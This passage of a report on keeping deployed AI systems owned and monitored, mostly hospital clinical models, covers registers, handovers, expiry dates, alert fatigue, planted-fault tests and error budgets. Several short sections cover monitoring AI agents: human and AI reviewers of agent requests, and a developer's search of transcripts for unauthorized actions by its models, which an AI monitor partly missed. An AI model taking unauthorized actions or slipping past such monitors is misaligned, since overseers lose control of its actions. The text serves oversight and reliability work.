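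There is good evidence for the criticism that rules produce paperwork rather than monitoring. The 810 fields VA completed did not improve oversight of its chat tools, because those tools weren't in the high-impact category. JPMorgan's reviewers recorded a weakness that the trading office never fixed. Rao and colleagues list compliance and functionality as separate kinds of monitoring, and an organization can document compliance on a form without anyone having checked functionality.

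Self-reporting makes it harder for regulators to detect when attention has faded. Agencies classify their own systems, banks choose their own monitoring schedules, and EU providers will write their own monitoring plans. An organization that has stopped paying attention to a system is unlikely to report the lapse, since it may not be aware of it. The evidence supports having outsiders inspect how people use a system much more than it supports having the owner fill in forms. But inspections are expensive, and an inspector general can't inspect every system.

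None of these regimes publishes how long failures take to detect, so nobody can compare how quickly organizations notice them with and without a duty to look. The 2026 bank guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so regulators could make this comparison between banks just above and just below that size. Examiners already have access to both groups' records. They would need to ask each bank when its models began to fail and when somebody noticed, and they could publish the totals without naming any bank.

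## How can responsibility outlast the people who built the system?

Outside inspectors may visit a hospital only once every few years, so between visits the hospital has to make sure that each deployed system still has an owner. Many of the methods for this come from software companies and banks, and much of the writing about them is advice. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms such as audit logs and drift monitors. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic use, over a long period or as part of an organization's decision-making.

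Some hospitals have much more developed procedures for reviewing new AI tools than for overseeing those already in use. At Bryan Health, a hospital system in Nebraska, five groups of reviewers each ask 12 questions about a proposed AI tool. Bryan was still defining how to oversee tools after launch when *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) described its process.

### A list of what is running

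Nobody can look after a system they don't know about, so most advice starts with an inventory. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person. The 2011 US bank guidance also asked banks to list how long they expected each model to remain valid, so the inventory can show when a model is due for review.

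Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The requirement covers rules that clinicians wrote by hand, which is sensible given how long the thyroid reminder in Boston failed. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported that the program was managing 52 models. HealthLeaders reports that Duke is investing in roughly 80 AI products, but that count may include products that haven't launched.

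These are case reports, and the counts don't show whether the listed models work better or fail for less time. Duke also has an interest in the program's reputation. Economou works for it, and Duke Health helped the consulting firm Avanade develop a software platform for AI governance.

Many hospitals seem to have an AI committee but no reliable list of the AI tools they use. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an online book, cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee and 10% had an automated inventory of the tools in clinical use. One of the survey's sponsors, Censinet, sells risk management software. The 10% figure would also exclude a hospital that keeps a careful inventory in a spreadsheet.

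An inventory takes little time if somebody keeps it up to date. At one hour per model per year, the hospital with 40 models would use 40 of its team's 1,820 upkeep hours. The main weakness of an inventory is that it misses systems nobody thinks to register. The University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, is confident that its AI committee knows about models built in-house. But Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* that the committee may not know about AI inside a larger product that the supplier doesn't market as an algorithm.

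### A person, a team or a role

A register entry that names the data scientist as owner is wrong as soon as they leave. Naming "the data science team" instead can keep the entry correct for years, but every member may assume that a colleague is watching the score. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a case study of clinical AI, warns that responsibility can spread across departments in this way.

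Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organizations have to assign oversight explicitly to people who understand the system and can intervene. Otherwise organizations create an illusion of control, in which someone is responsible for preventing harm but has no power to prevent it. A successor at the hospital who can't suspend the call list is in that position.

Hospital programs often name people in several roles. Duke gives each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Joyce and colleagues recommend an internal technology owner even for a purchased tool, and some health systems appoint someone from the IT staff. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organizations that divide responsibility among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional.

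Suppose each of these people has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and the hospital replaces nobody. A single owner has a 51% chance of remaining after three years. With two owners, the chance that at least one remains is 76%, and with three it is 88%. The real chances are probably lower, because a reorganization can remove all three at once. If only the clinical lead remains, they may not know why the pharmacy data needs a rerun after every software update.

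UW Health gives responsibility for its models to a standing group. It began with a temporary working group for each application, but as the number of applications grew, nobody had an overview of all the models. It then created a central committee that sets up a sub-committee for each application. The sub-committees keep meeting on a fixed schedule for years after launch, so the meetings continue when a member leaves.

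Assigning a group to each application takes a lot of staff time. If six people meet for an hour every quarter, they spend a combined 24 hours a year on one application, or 960 hours on 40. A hospital could reserve such groups for models that might seriously harm patients and give other models, such as the cafeteria forecast, one owner and a deputy.

### When the owner leaves

An organization can link its inventory to its personnel records so that it immediately gets a list of everything a departing employee owned. The employee's manager then becomes the temporary owner and has, say, 30 days to find a permanent one. Joyce and colleagues recommend reassigning accountability whenever staff change roles or leave, but this is advice rather than a tested procedure.

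Reassignment can fail when a data scientist moves to another department, because the personnel system may not record the move as a departure. A manager may also inherit 15 systems and never look at any of them. Facebook had trouble finding suitable new owners for some systems, even with software that suggested candidates.

Periodically asking owners to confirm that they have reviewed their part of a system can catch some of what reassignment misses. NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, did this for its clinical decision support, the alerts and reminders that doctors see. According to *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*, staff had previously reviewed alerts only as the need arose. NYU Langone then moved its inventory of alerts from a spreadsheet to a platform that can message each alert's owner. The owner follows a link, checks the alert's details and how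 often it fires, and records the review. A committee can see which owners have done so.

This case report describes a new procedure but does not compare how well alerts worked before and after it. NYU Langone was just beginning to review all its alerts and had found support from senior leaders particularly important.

An owner can also confirm a system without looking at it, especially if the message asks only for a yes or no. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes better questions for an organization's leaders, such as who is monitoring the system and what would make them shut it down. An owner who can't answer them is probably its owner in name only. At ten minutes per model every quarter, asking these questions for 40 models would take about 27 hours a year.

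### Registers that go stale

A register also needs upkeep, so it could decay like the systems it lists. Suppose 10% of owners change every four months, as at Facebook. If the hospital corrects its register once a year, about 27% of the names are wrong just before each correction, and 14% on average. Quarterly corrections reduce the average to about 4%.

Those corrections won't help with systems that were never registered. To find them, the hospital can compare its register with a list compiled independently. Suppose the register has 40 models, and a search of the hospital's scheduled computer jobs finds 30, of which 24 are on the register. The search found 60% of the registered models. If it found the same share of unregistered ones, the hospital has about 50 models in total. About ten are unregistered, including six that the search found and about four that are on neither list.

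Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a model's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. AI features inside purchased software are likely to be missing from both lists, so the true number could be well above 50.

The hospital can also make the register hard to ignore by giving a model access to patient data only while its entry is current. People then have a reason to correct the entry, although someone in a hurry may type in a colleague's name.

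Someone still has to look after the register. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), which offers a model for organizing AI governance, recommends regular "health checks" that cover each system, its monitoring, and the health checks themselves. Someone has to keep these checks going too, but a senior executive can realistically keep track of one register and one review schedule. Stanford Health Care's top executives sit on its AI committees, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

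### Handing over a fault

Written handovers tend to omit whatever the builder finds too obvious to mention. The hospital can look for these gaps by giving the successor a fault to fix while the data scientist is still there. A colleague feeds a copy of the readmission system creatinine readings in the wrong units. Using only the written notes, the successor has to find the cause, decide whether to suspend the call list and tell the right people. The data scientist watches without helping and writes down anything the notes don't explain.

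They can then update the notes and try a different fault, such as late pharmacy records. If two people spend four hours on each of the two faults, a handover takes 16 staff hours. Ten handovers a year would take 160 hours, or about 9% of the team's upkeep time.

Google's engineers use similar exercises for ordinary software. One engineer plays the person on call while another describes the symptoms of an outage, often a real one from the past (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, *Site Reliability Engineering*, 2016). This company account of its own practice makes the idea credible, but it doesn't measure how much sooner trained engineers find faults in a machine learning system.

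The exercise covers only faults that somebody thought to include, and a successor who notices that the units are wrong may still miss a slow decline. It may also come too late if the builder gives two weeks' notice or loses their job overnight, as most of AllHere's staff apparently did. A hospital could avoid the timing problem by running the exercise every year with the deputy.

### Expiry dates

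Most systems run until somebody switches them off, so a forgotten system keeps running. A system with an expiry date stops or falls back to a simpler method unless somebody renews it.

The Chromium project's guidelines require every usage measurement collected by Google's Chrome browser to have listed owners and an expiry date. After that date the measurement disappears from the dashboard unless somebody extends it, though a tool automatically extends the ones people consult often. Extending whatever is used often makes sense for a chart but would be a bad idea for the readmission score, since nurses may use it every day without anyone checking whether it is right.

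*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for AI health systems that change over time, if there is no way to monitor their performance. A system would get a short license and then have to pass validation again.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital certificates that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check. Each deployment would be scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings it would have to reach a minimum on all five, so a high score for human control could not make up for a low one for auditability. The certificate would expire on a set date, and the issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or drift. Someone would have to pay for the assessments and set the minimums,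 and the certificate's reliability would depend on the evidence used to assess the deployment.

Expiry dates can also do damage. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on the British network O2. Equifax's expired certificate, by contrast, went unnoticed for months. So when an AI system expires, users need to see that something has changed and have another way to do their work.

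### What happens at renewal

Suppose the readmission score expires on September 30 each year.

| Date | What should happen | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | The owner, deputy and head of nursing get a renewal request | Their managers get it a week later |
| July 31 | The owner submits the past year's results, a list of users and a comparison with a simple rule | The manager assigns someone else |
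| August 31 | A senior clinician who doesn't work on the score renews it, renews it briefly pending repairs, or retires it | The nurses prepare to use the simple rule |
| September 15 | The nurses try the simple rule for a day | The chief medical officer gets a warning |
| September 30 | The renewed score continues | The call list switches to the simple rule and carries a notice explaining why |

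The simple rule might be to call patients who have had at least two other admissions in the past year. Suppose that out of every 1,000 patients, 175 would return without a call, and the nurses can call 200. The call list would include 120 of those 175 patients if it were chosen by a score that works well, 90 if chosen by the simple rule, 70 if chosen by a score that has worsened unnoticed, and 35 if chosen at random.

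If the hospital discharges 250 patients a week and a healthy score lapses by mistake for one week, the nurses miss seven or eight patients they would otherwise have called. If the degraded score runs for another year, they miss about 260 patients the simple rule would have found. On these numbers, the hospital can tolerate quite a few accidental lapses to catch one bad score.

If a sepsis alarm has no good substitute, turning it off for even a short time might kill a patient. The hospital could let the alarm keep running after its review deadline, but notify the chief medical officer every day and block the AI team's next launch until somebody reviews the alarm. By contrast, an agent that pays invoices can usually just stop at its deadline, because most invoices can wait a few days.

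Renewal can become routine paperwork, like a bank's yearly review. Requiring new outcome data makes this less likely, and so does having someone who didn't build the score make the decision. Spreading the renewal dates over the year also helps, because if all 40 models expire on December 31, the team will probably renew most of them without checking.

### Deciding to retire a system

Some systems should be retired even though they still work. UW Health used a model to predict busy days in one emergency department so that managers could decide whether to call in another doctor. As patient numbers gradually rose, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the extra shift or the model.

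Liao and colleagues report ten deployments, two retirements and one model that the committee stopped before launch, across nine applications. They see the retirements as evidence that monitoring works. But they define retirement as removing a model that is no longer necessary, and exclude models removed for errors or poor performance. The retirements therefore don't show how often monitoring catches a failing model, though they suggest that a standing group will sometimes ask whether a working model is still needed.

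Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans specify who must act when a measure changes and what they should do. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) say in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* that the plans support decisions about which systems to update, modify or decommission. They also acknowledge that monitoring is costly and that parts of a hospital may define success differently. Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, said in a January 2026 webinar that organizations need to identify unsuccessful uses quickly and end them. Healthcare Innovation's report of the talk does not give the number of uses Stanford has ended.

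### Finding out who still uses a score

Before switching off the readmission score, the hospital has to find its undeclared consumers, such as the bed-planning office. Database logs can show which people and programs have read the score. The logs should cover at least 13 months, to catch reports that run once a year. Staff can also search the hospital's code for the name of the table that stores the score. Neither method will find a manager who gets the numbers in a monthly email from a colleague.

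A short planned outage can reveal some of the remaining users, because they complain. Beyer and colleagues explain that Google does this with Chubby, an internal service that helps other programs coordinate. Chubby failed so rarely that teams began to assume it never would. If it has had too few real failures in a quarter, engineers now shut it down briefly to expose programs that can't cope without it.

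Outages mostly reveal frequent users. A one-day outage on a random date will affect everyone who uses the score daily but has only about a one in 30 chance of affecting a monthly report. The hospital should therefore include the last day of a month or quarter in the outage. It should also make the score return an error rather than a blank, because a program may read a blank as zero and treat every patient as low-risk.

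### Shutting down in stages

The hospital can stop accepting new users of the old score, then run the new records system's score alongside it for a few months. Once the nurses have the replacement, the hospital can turn the old score off for short periods. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, did something similar in 2020 when it ended password logins for programs that connect to it. It turned those logins off for a few hours on two announced dates, so that users who had missed the emails would find out while they still had time to adapt.

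After the final switch-off, the team should keep the ability to restore the score for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and then remove its scheduled jobs, alerts and access keys. The team also needs to archive the model and its past predictions in case a patient or regulator asks about an old decision. If the system is an agent, the team should remove its access keys first, because an agent with working keys can still act.

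Leaving the last steps undone is risky, as Knight Capital found when new code switched its abandoned Power Peg function back on. Meta has automated much of this cleanup for ordinary software. *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that the company's system had deleted more than 100 million lines of unused code in five years. Code is easier to remove than a clinical score because a program can often confirm that nothing else calls the code.

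Retiring some systems leaves a team more time for each of the others. If the team with 40 models retires ten, its 35 weekly hours allow 70 minutes per model instead of about 53, and the false alarms in the earlier example fall from 20 a day to 15. The ten models had been taking 455 hours a year, so if each shutdown takes 20 hours, the team recovers the time in a little over five months.

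## How can monitoring be kept working and alerts kept read?

Models kept after a renewal review still need monitoring, and there is little good evidence on how to sustain it. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Nine of these evaluate it in live production, and 24 test it offline or under controlled conditions. The other 45 offer no formal evaluation, and most of those are websites for monitoring tools.

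The sources also cover software more than people. Thirty report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only ten address them, mostly with simpler dashboards, documentation and general process advice. Making a dashboard usable by anyone doesn't make anyone responsible for checking it. Nineteen sources address alert quality, but Naveed and colleagues still list repeated and false alerts as an open problem.

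Some of the better measurements come from related fields such as medicine, where hospitals show alerts to doctors and nurses. These measurements probably apply only partly to AI monitoring.

### Fewer alerts, each with a job attached

Google's reliability engineers try to interrupt a person with an alert only if that person has to do something, as Beyer and colleagues describe in their book. At the hospital, "Creatinine is 88 times its usual level: suspend the call list and phone the laboratory" is a better alert than "creatinine distribution has shifted" because it includes the action to take. If the team can't name an action, it should put the measurement on a chart instead of sending an alert.

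*Why do users override alerts?* makes a similar distinction for clinical alerts. A message that a patient is due a flu vaccine, with a button to order it, is actionable, but one that only displays a child's raised warning score is not. According to the paper, people don't accept about 90% of clinical alerts, in some cases for good reasons.

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried to cut such alerts through a program called Clickbusters, which ran for two three-month rounds. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists volunteered to review alerts and competed for prizes. They first looked at the clinical reason for each alert and how often people disregarded it. Before the program, the hospital had 419 alerts, which fired about 488,000 times a week. The volunteers reviewed 84, turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. VUMC (2022), the center's news service, reports 71,227 fewer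 firings a week, a drop of about 15%.

The announcement describes all the eliminated firings as interruptive, meaning that staff must respond before continuing. That can't be right, because only about 43,000 firings a week were interruptive before the program. At least 28,000 of the eliminated firings must have been quieter messages, so staff probably gained less relief than the announcement implies. Still, the reviewers found something to change in 52 of 84 alerts, which is a lot for a system already in daily use.

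A team may get much of the benefit of review without reviewing every alert. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A standing panel of more than 30 experts reviewed the worst ones in a single session. But about half of the interruptions came from alerts with regulatory or compliance purposes, which a hospital can't simply switch off.

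The panel didn't recognize one of the fastest-growing alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. It rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking. According to interviews, its designers had wanted a list for infection control administrators. Somebody later changed it to interrupt nurses, who thought the job wasn't theirs. People who requested a new alert had to report on it within three months of launch, but it was unclear who on the clinical side would keep refining it after that. Al Wahsh and colleagues concluded that every alert needs an owner after launch, and they recommended sending the isolation alert only to the administrators. They don't give before-and-after totals for the whole program.

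In the study *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that those alerts had little effect, although a study of overall prescribing could miss a rare case in which one would have prevented harm.

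Lower alarm counts don't guarantee that people feel or work any better. In an intensive care pilot, alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319 after staff changed the default settings, yet the paper's title describes the changes as *Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*. Only 24 nurses answered both surveys, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Another intensive care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, counted 552 false alarms before nurses received a manual and 255 afterwards. But true alarms, including a few technical ones, nearly doubled, from 142 to 267. The manual can't easily explain that increase, so the patients or the way staff classified alarms may have differed between the two periods.

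Redesigns can also backfire. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that fired 12,872 times a week before a redesign and 42,527 times afterwards. People clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods.

Training seems to work better with a reminder at the point of use. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, intensive care nurses got a visible bedside prompt along with a checklist. They removed unnecessary alarm settings more often and responded faster.

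An alert isn't worth deleting just because nobody has acted on it. A team would still want an alert for a total loss of laboratory data even if it hadn't fired in three years. An override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision rather than fatigue, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. The review recommends tracking response times, reasons for overrides and patient outcomes as well as the override rate. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* says the ideal number of alerts is unknown and cites earlier research in which people ignored up to 96% of them.

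### Grouping alerts that share a cause

One broken feed can set off dozens of alerts. Meta's models may have tens of thousands of inputs, and the company retrains them every few hours or days. Its engineers first set an alert for any input whose share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30%, but it produced so many false alarms that they silenced it. Some found that adjusting the thresholds by hand helped, but this took too much work, and they eventually abandoned the method. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes what was built instead.

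Their method, called GATE, summarizes each day's data with six statistics for every input, such as the average and the share of missing values. It converts each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations from that input's recent average. It then groups inputs that tend to move together and averages the sizes of the z-scores within each group. It sends an alert only if the day's group averages are far from those of the most similar past healthy days. Comparing each day with several past days, instead of only the day before, prevents false alerts on an ordinary Monday that differs from the weekend.

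The researchers tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram systems. They set each method to catch 90% of the failures and compared precision, the share of alerts that were right. Their best method was 2.9 times as precise as an earlier one on the first dataset and 1.3 times as precise on the second. The second dataset had failures on roughly half of its days, so even a crude method would often have been right. These are relative gains over short periods at one company, where Shankar was an intern during the work.

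The groups also help with diagnosis. When the performance of one model with more than 10,000 inputs dropped, engineers searched for the cause for several days without finding it, because most of the inputs were odd in some way. The inputs in the most unusual group mostly had names related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound.

Averaging can hide a fault in a single input, though. Suppose the readmission model has a group of 12 laboratory inputs whose z-scores have an average size of about 0.8 on a normal day. If a fault moves all 12 by three standard deviations, the average rises to about 3, and the team gets one alert instead of 12. If a fault moves only one input by six standard deviations, the average rises to about 1.2, and the team may get no alert. Often this won't matter, because the other inputs in the group carry similar information. But the hospital should keep a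 separate check on any input the model relies on heavily, such as creatinine.

### Agreeing in advance when a system is broken

Even a precise alert needs somebody whose job is to answer it. Google's guidance is hard for a small team to follow, because Beyer and colleagues recommend at least eight engineers for round-the-clock cover at one site, with two on duty at any time and no more than two incidents per shift. The hospital has about one person's time for upkeep. It could name one person to answer alerts each working day and give the overnight help desk a one-page instruction for switching the call list to the simple rule. That would at least avoid what happened at Knight Capital, where the recipients of 97 emails didn't read them.

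Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who approve AI agents' actions and training them to recognize their own fatigue. They also want software to slow these reviewers down at important decisions. They draw these proposals from research on other kinds of automation.

The person on duty also needs a performance target, set in advance, to judge when a problem is bad enough to act on. The hospital might decide that in any four weeks, at least 95% of patients should get a score based on laboratory results less than a day old. It discharges 1,000 patients in that time, so it can tolerate 50 scores based on older results. If the feed fails for a whole day, about 36 patients get outdated scores, which is most of that allowance, and a second day exceeds it. Once the allowance is exceeded, the call list switches to the simple rule, and the team launches nothing new until the feed is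 reliable again.

Google runs ordinary software this way and calls the allowance an error budget. The freeze on launches is the part that helps an organization whose attention fades, because it makes neglected upkeep a problem for the people who want the next launch. A committee can still loosen the target after every breach, as in the earlier example of the falling accuracy limit, so it helps if someone outside the team has to approve any change to the target.

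Fresh data won't reveal concept drift, so the hospital also needs a target based on outcomes. The target could be that no more than 10% of patients who score below the threshold return within 30 days. Nurses don't call these patients, so their outcomes aren't distorted by calls as those of high-scoring patients are. In the earlier example, the share who returned rose from 7% to 18% when the rehabilitation clinic closed, so the hospital would have missed this target about a month after the first full group of patients went home.

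Staff need time set aside for this work. Google limits its reliability engineers to spending half their time on operations, so that daily problems don't crowd out longer projects. The hospital has the reverse problem and would need to keep launches from crowding out upkeep. One way is to put the 35 weekly hours in people's calendars and record every hour spent on a launch instead, so that a manager can see the total.

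After a failure, the team writes a post-mortem with a list of fixes, but the same pressures then apply to those fixes, as they did to JPMorgan's spreadsheets. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which is about deliberately probing AI systems for flaws, recommends tracking each finding, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fix causes no new problem. Without these steps, they argue, red teaming is only for show.

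The hospital could apply the same rule to its post-mortems. Each fix would get an owner, a deadline and a test that reproduces the original fault. After the creatinine failure, for example, someone would send readings in the wrong units to the repaired system and close the ticket only if the alert arrived. Staff would meet monthly to review overdue fixes. Counting completed fixes isn't enough, because a team can finish nine easy ones, such as updating a document, and leave undone the one that would have prevented the failure.

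### Planting faults to test the monitors

A monitor that stops is easy to catch if another program checks for regular messages from it. The nightly job that compares predictions with outcomes could send a message when it finishes, and a separate timer could alert the person on duty if none arrives by 7 a.m. Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google recommended something similar in *The ML Test Score* (2017). If a model depends on a list of the most popular films, for instance, the team should track the list's age, so that an alert goes out when the process that updates it stops.

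The message has to include evidence that the job did its work. The broken job described at the start read an empty table and would still have finished on time every night. If its message had also given the number of patients compared, a zero would have revealed the fault. Equifax's device was also running, but a count of the connections it inspected would have dropped to zero when its certificate expired.

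These signals still don't show whether the monitor can recognize a fault or whether anybody responds. The hospital can test both by planting a fault. Someone feeds a day of creatinine readings in the wrong units to a copy of the readmission system, so that no patient's score changes, and sends the copy's alerts through the normal channel. They time how long the person on duty takes to find the cause, and reveal the test as soon as that person has responded.

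A few successes are weak evidence of a high detection rate. If the team catches ten planted faults out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, since a team with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time. Faults copied from past failures, at the hospital or elsewhere, make a better test than faults the monitor was built to find, which teams may be tempted to use.

Airports have tested their screeners for decades with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was artificial. This gives the airport a running record of what its screeners miss, which most AI teams lack. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) used such records from working screeners and found that detection fell in sessions longer than ten minutes when bags were arriving quickly.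 An airport can respond by shortening sessions at busy times.

Planted images may also keep screeners alert, but this is less certain. In a laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers keep finding targets during later periods when targets were rare. That supports the idea, but the volunteers were not screeners, and they practiced in bursts, whereas planted images appear occasionally and without warning.

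Planted faults would do little to hold the hospital team's attention until the team cuts its false alarms. At the loosest threshold in the earlier example, the team gets 1,000 false alarms and about one real alert in 50 days. Five planted faults would raise the share of alerts that deserve a response from 0.08% to about 0.6%. At the strictest threshold, with ten false alarms, five planted faults large enough to trigger an alert would raise that share from 3% to about 35%.

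### The ML Test Score and Google's teams in 2017

Breck and colleagues also proposed the ML Test Score, which grades how well a team tests and monitors its models. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a strong section can't make up for a weak one.

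| Section | Points for a hypothetical hospital |
|---|---|
| Data | 4.5 |
| Model development | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 2.5 |
| Monitoring | 1 |

This hospital scores 1. On the paper's scale, a score above 0 and up to 1 means a system may have serious holes in reliability, above 3 and up to 5 means it has strong automated testing and monitoring, and above 5 is exceptional. One more automatic monitoring test would raise the hospital's score to 2, but two more data tests would leave it at 1.

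Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google about which tests they used. They published the average score for each test but not each team's final score. No more than 80% of the teams used any one test, though at least half earned some credit on most of the tests. One of the least common tests checked for training-serving skew, in which a system computes the same input differently in training and in live use. Such skew had caused failures for many teams but was hard to test for.

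Several teams said they didn't need to check their data because a larger team upstream would notice any problem. Others said they didn't need their own monitoring because the engineers of a larger downstream system would notice. Both were partly right, but a small system's errors can go unnoticed among the normal variation in a larger one. The interviews prompted some teams to act. One discovered that a thousand lines of code that created its inputs had no tests.

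These results are nine years old and come from a company with an unusually strong testing culture, so they are weak evidence of what teams do now. The score also gives an automatic test a full point even if its alerts go to a folder that nobody opens. A team could therefore keep a high score for years while its attention faded, unless it also counted how many alerts somebody had answered.

### Automatic retraining and AI that reads logs

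Automation can preserve work that would otherwise depend on one person's memory. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model that one engineer retrains by hand once or twice a year. If the engineer leaves, even careful instructions may be out of date by the next retraining. A process that runs every week keeps working, or at least fails visibly.

But a model that retrains itself can also learn faulty data as normal. Suppose the readmission model retrains every week, and the laboratory switches to the wrong units. The new version learns that healthy patients have a creatinine of 88. It passes its check because the records set aside for testing contain the same error. When the laboratory corrects the units, the model misreads everyone again. Shankar and colleagues describe this pattern at Meta, where fixing a bug often takes longer than retraining the models. Blocking every suspicious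 update creates another problem, because the version in use then goes stale.

An automatic check on new versions needs to compare each one with both the previous version and a fixed minimum. The first comparison catches a sudden drop in accuracy but misses a slow one. A model that is updated monthly and loses half a percentage point each time would always pass a one-point limit, yet be six points worse after a year. The fixed minimum catches this slow decline. Neither comparison detects a fault that is also in the test data, so the team also has to check the inputs and keep an older version ready to restore.

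AI can also reduce the work of reading logs. Anthropic's second search for unauthorized actions by its models covered about 481 million transcripts, which would take one person more than 900 years to read at a minute each, working day and night. But the AI agent that helped with the first search missed the January intrusion.

Evidence from commercial products is weaker. Naveed and colleagues found that vendors' claims dominate the literature on monitoring generative AI. For example, the monitoring company Sentry reports, without a formal evaluation, that its product helps engineers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster.

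AI may also help prune alerts. Researchers at Vanderbilt used machine learning to find patterns in the alerts that people had ignored, then turned those patterns into suggested rules. Experts still had to judge each suggestion. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* estimates that the suggestions they approved could eliminate 9.3% of alert firings. Vanderbilt's staff had already found some of the same improvements by hand, so a hospital that has never reviewed its alerts might gain more.

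An AI reviewer can reduce how much a small team has to read. The accounting agent from earlier makes 1,000 requests in five working days, one of which would do harm. If the AI reviewer flags 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, a person has about 21 requests to read each week instead of 1,000. Spending five minutes on each of those would take an hour and three-quarters, while reading all 1,000 for 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

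The team can't easily tell if the AI reviewer gets worse, though. It misses one harmful request every ten weeks. If somebody also reads 25 random unflagged requests a week, they will find a missed one about once every seven and a half years. The team can detect a decline much sooner by planting requests. If they add ten harmful-looking requests a month to a copy of the log and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, the number it flags should drop from about nine to five.

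The AI reviewer is also a deployed system. It probably runs on a supplier's model, which may change without notice, and somebody chose its instructions and thresholds for a reason. It needs an owner and an entry in the register. Otherwise the hospital has shifted its attention from one system to the reviewer, and may stop paying attention to the reviewer too.

### A year's plan for 40 models

The hospital team has 35 hours a week for upkeep, or 1,820 hours a year. It could start by asking, for each model, what would happen if the output were wrong for a month. Someone outside the team should confirm the answers, because the team has less work to do when it labels a model low-risk. Suppose four models could seriously harm patients, 12 affect care or money in smaller ways, and 24 matter little.

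| Work | Hours per year | What goes unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Four high-risk models, such as the sepsis alarm: weekly reading of charts, monthly review of outcomes, full yearly audit | 582 | Nights and weekends; patient groups too small to show a change in a month |
| Twelve medium-risk models, such as the readmission score: monthly reading, quarterly review of outcomes, short yearly audit | 420 | Accuracy for up to three months, plus the wait for outcomes |
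| Twenty-four low-risk models, such as the cafeteria forecast: 15 minutes a quarter and a two-hour yearly check | 72 | Accuracy for up to a year; whether their monitors can detect a fault |
| Shared work: daily alert duty, planted faults, overdue fixes, the register, handovers | 344 | Models missing from the register |
| Repairs, refits and questions | 402 | Whatever is still waiting when the hours run out |

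A high-risk model gets about 2.8 hours a week, a medium-risk model 40 minutes, and a low-risk model 3.5 minutes. Under an equal split, each would get about 53 minutes. A full audit takes 57.5 hours per model by Stanford's figure, so the team would have time to audit only four.

Alert duty takes half an hour each working day, so the thresholds have to keep the number of alerts low enough to check in that time. The four high-risk models have 200 daily tests between them, which produce two false alarms a day at a false alarm rate of 1%. The 1,800 tests on the other 36 models use the strictest threshold, 0.01%, and produce about one false alarm every five or six days. Together, the tests produce roughly 15 false alarms a week, which at ten minutes each fill the two and a half hours available. The stricter threshold makes detection slower on the 36 models. Grouping related inputs should free some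 of the time for real faults.

The team plants two faults a month. Each high-risk model gets three a year, and each medium-risk model gets one. The low-risk models get none and have only a timer that detects when their monitors stop.

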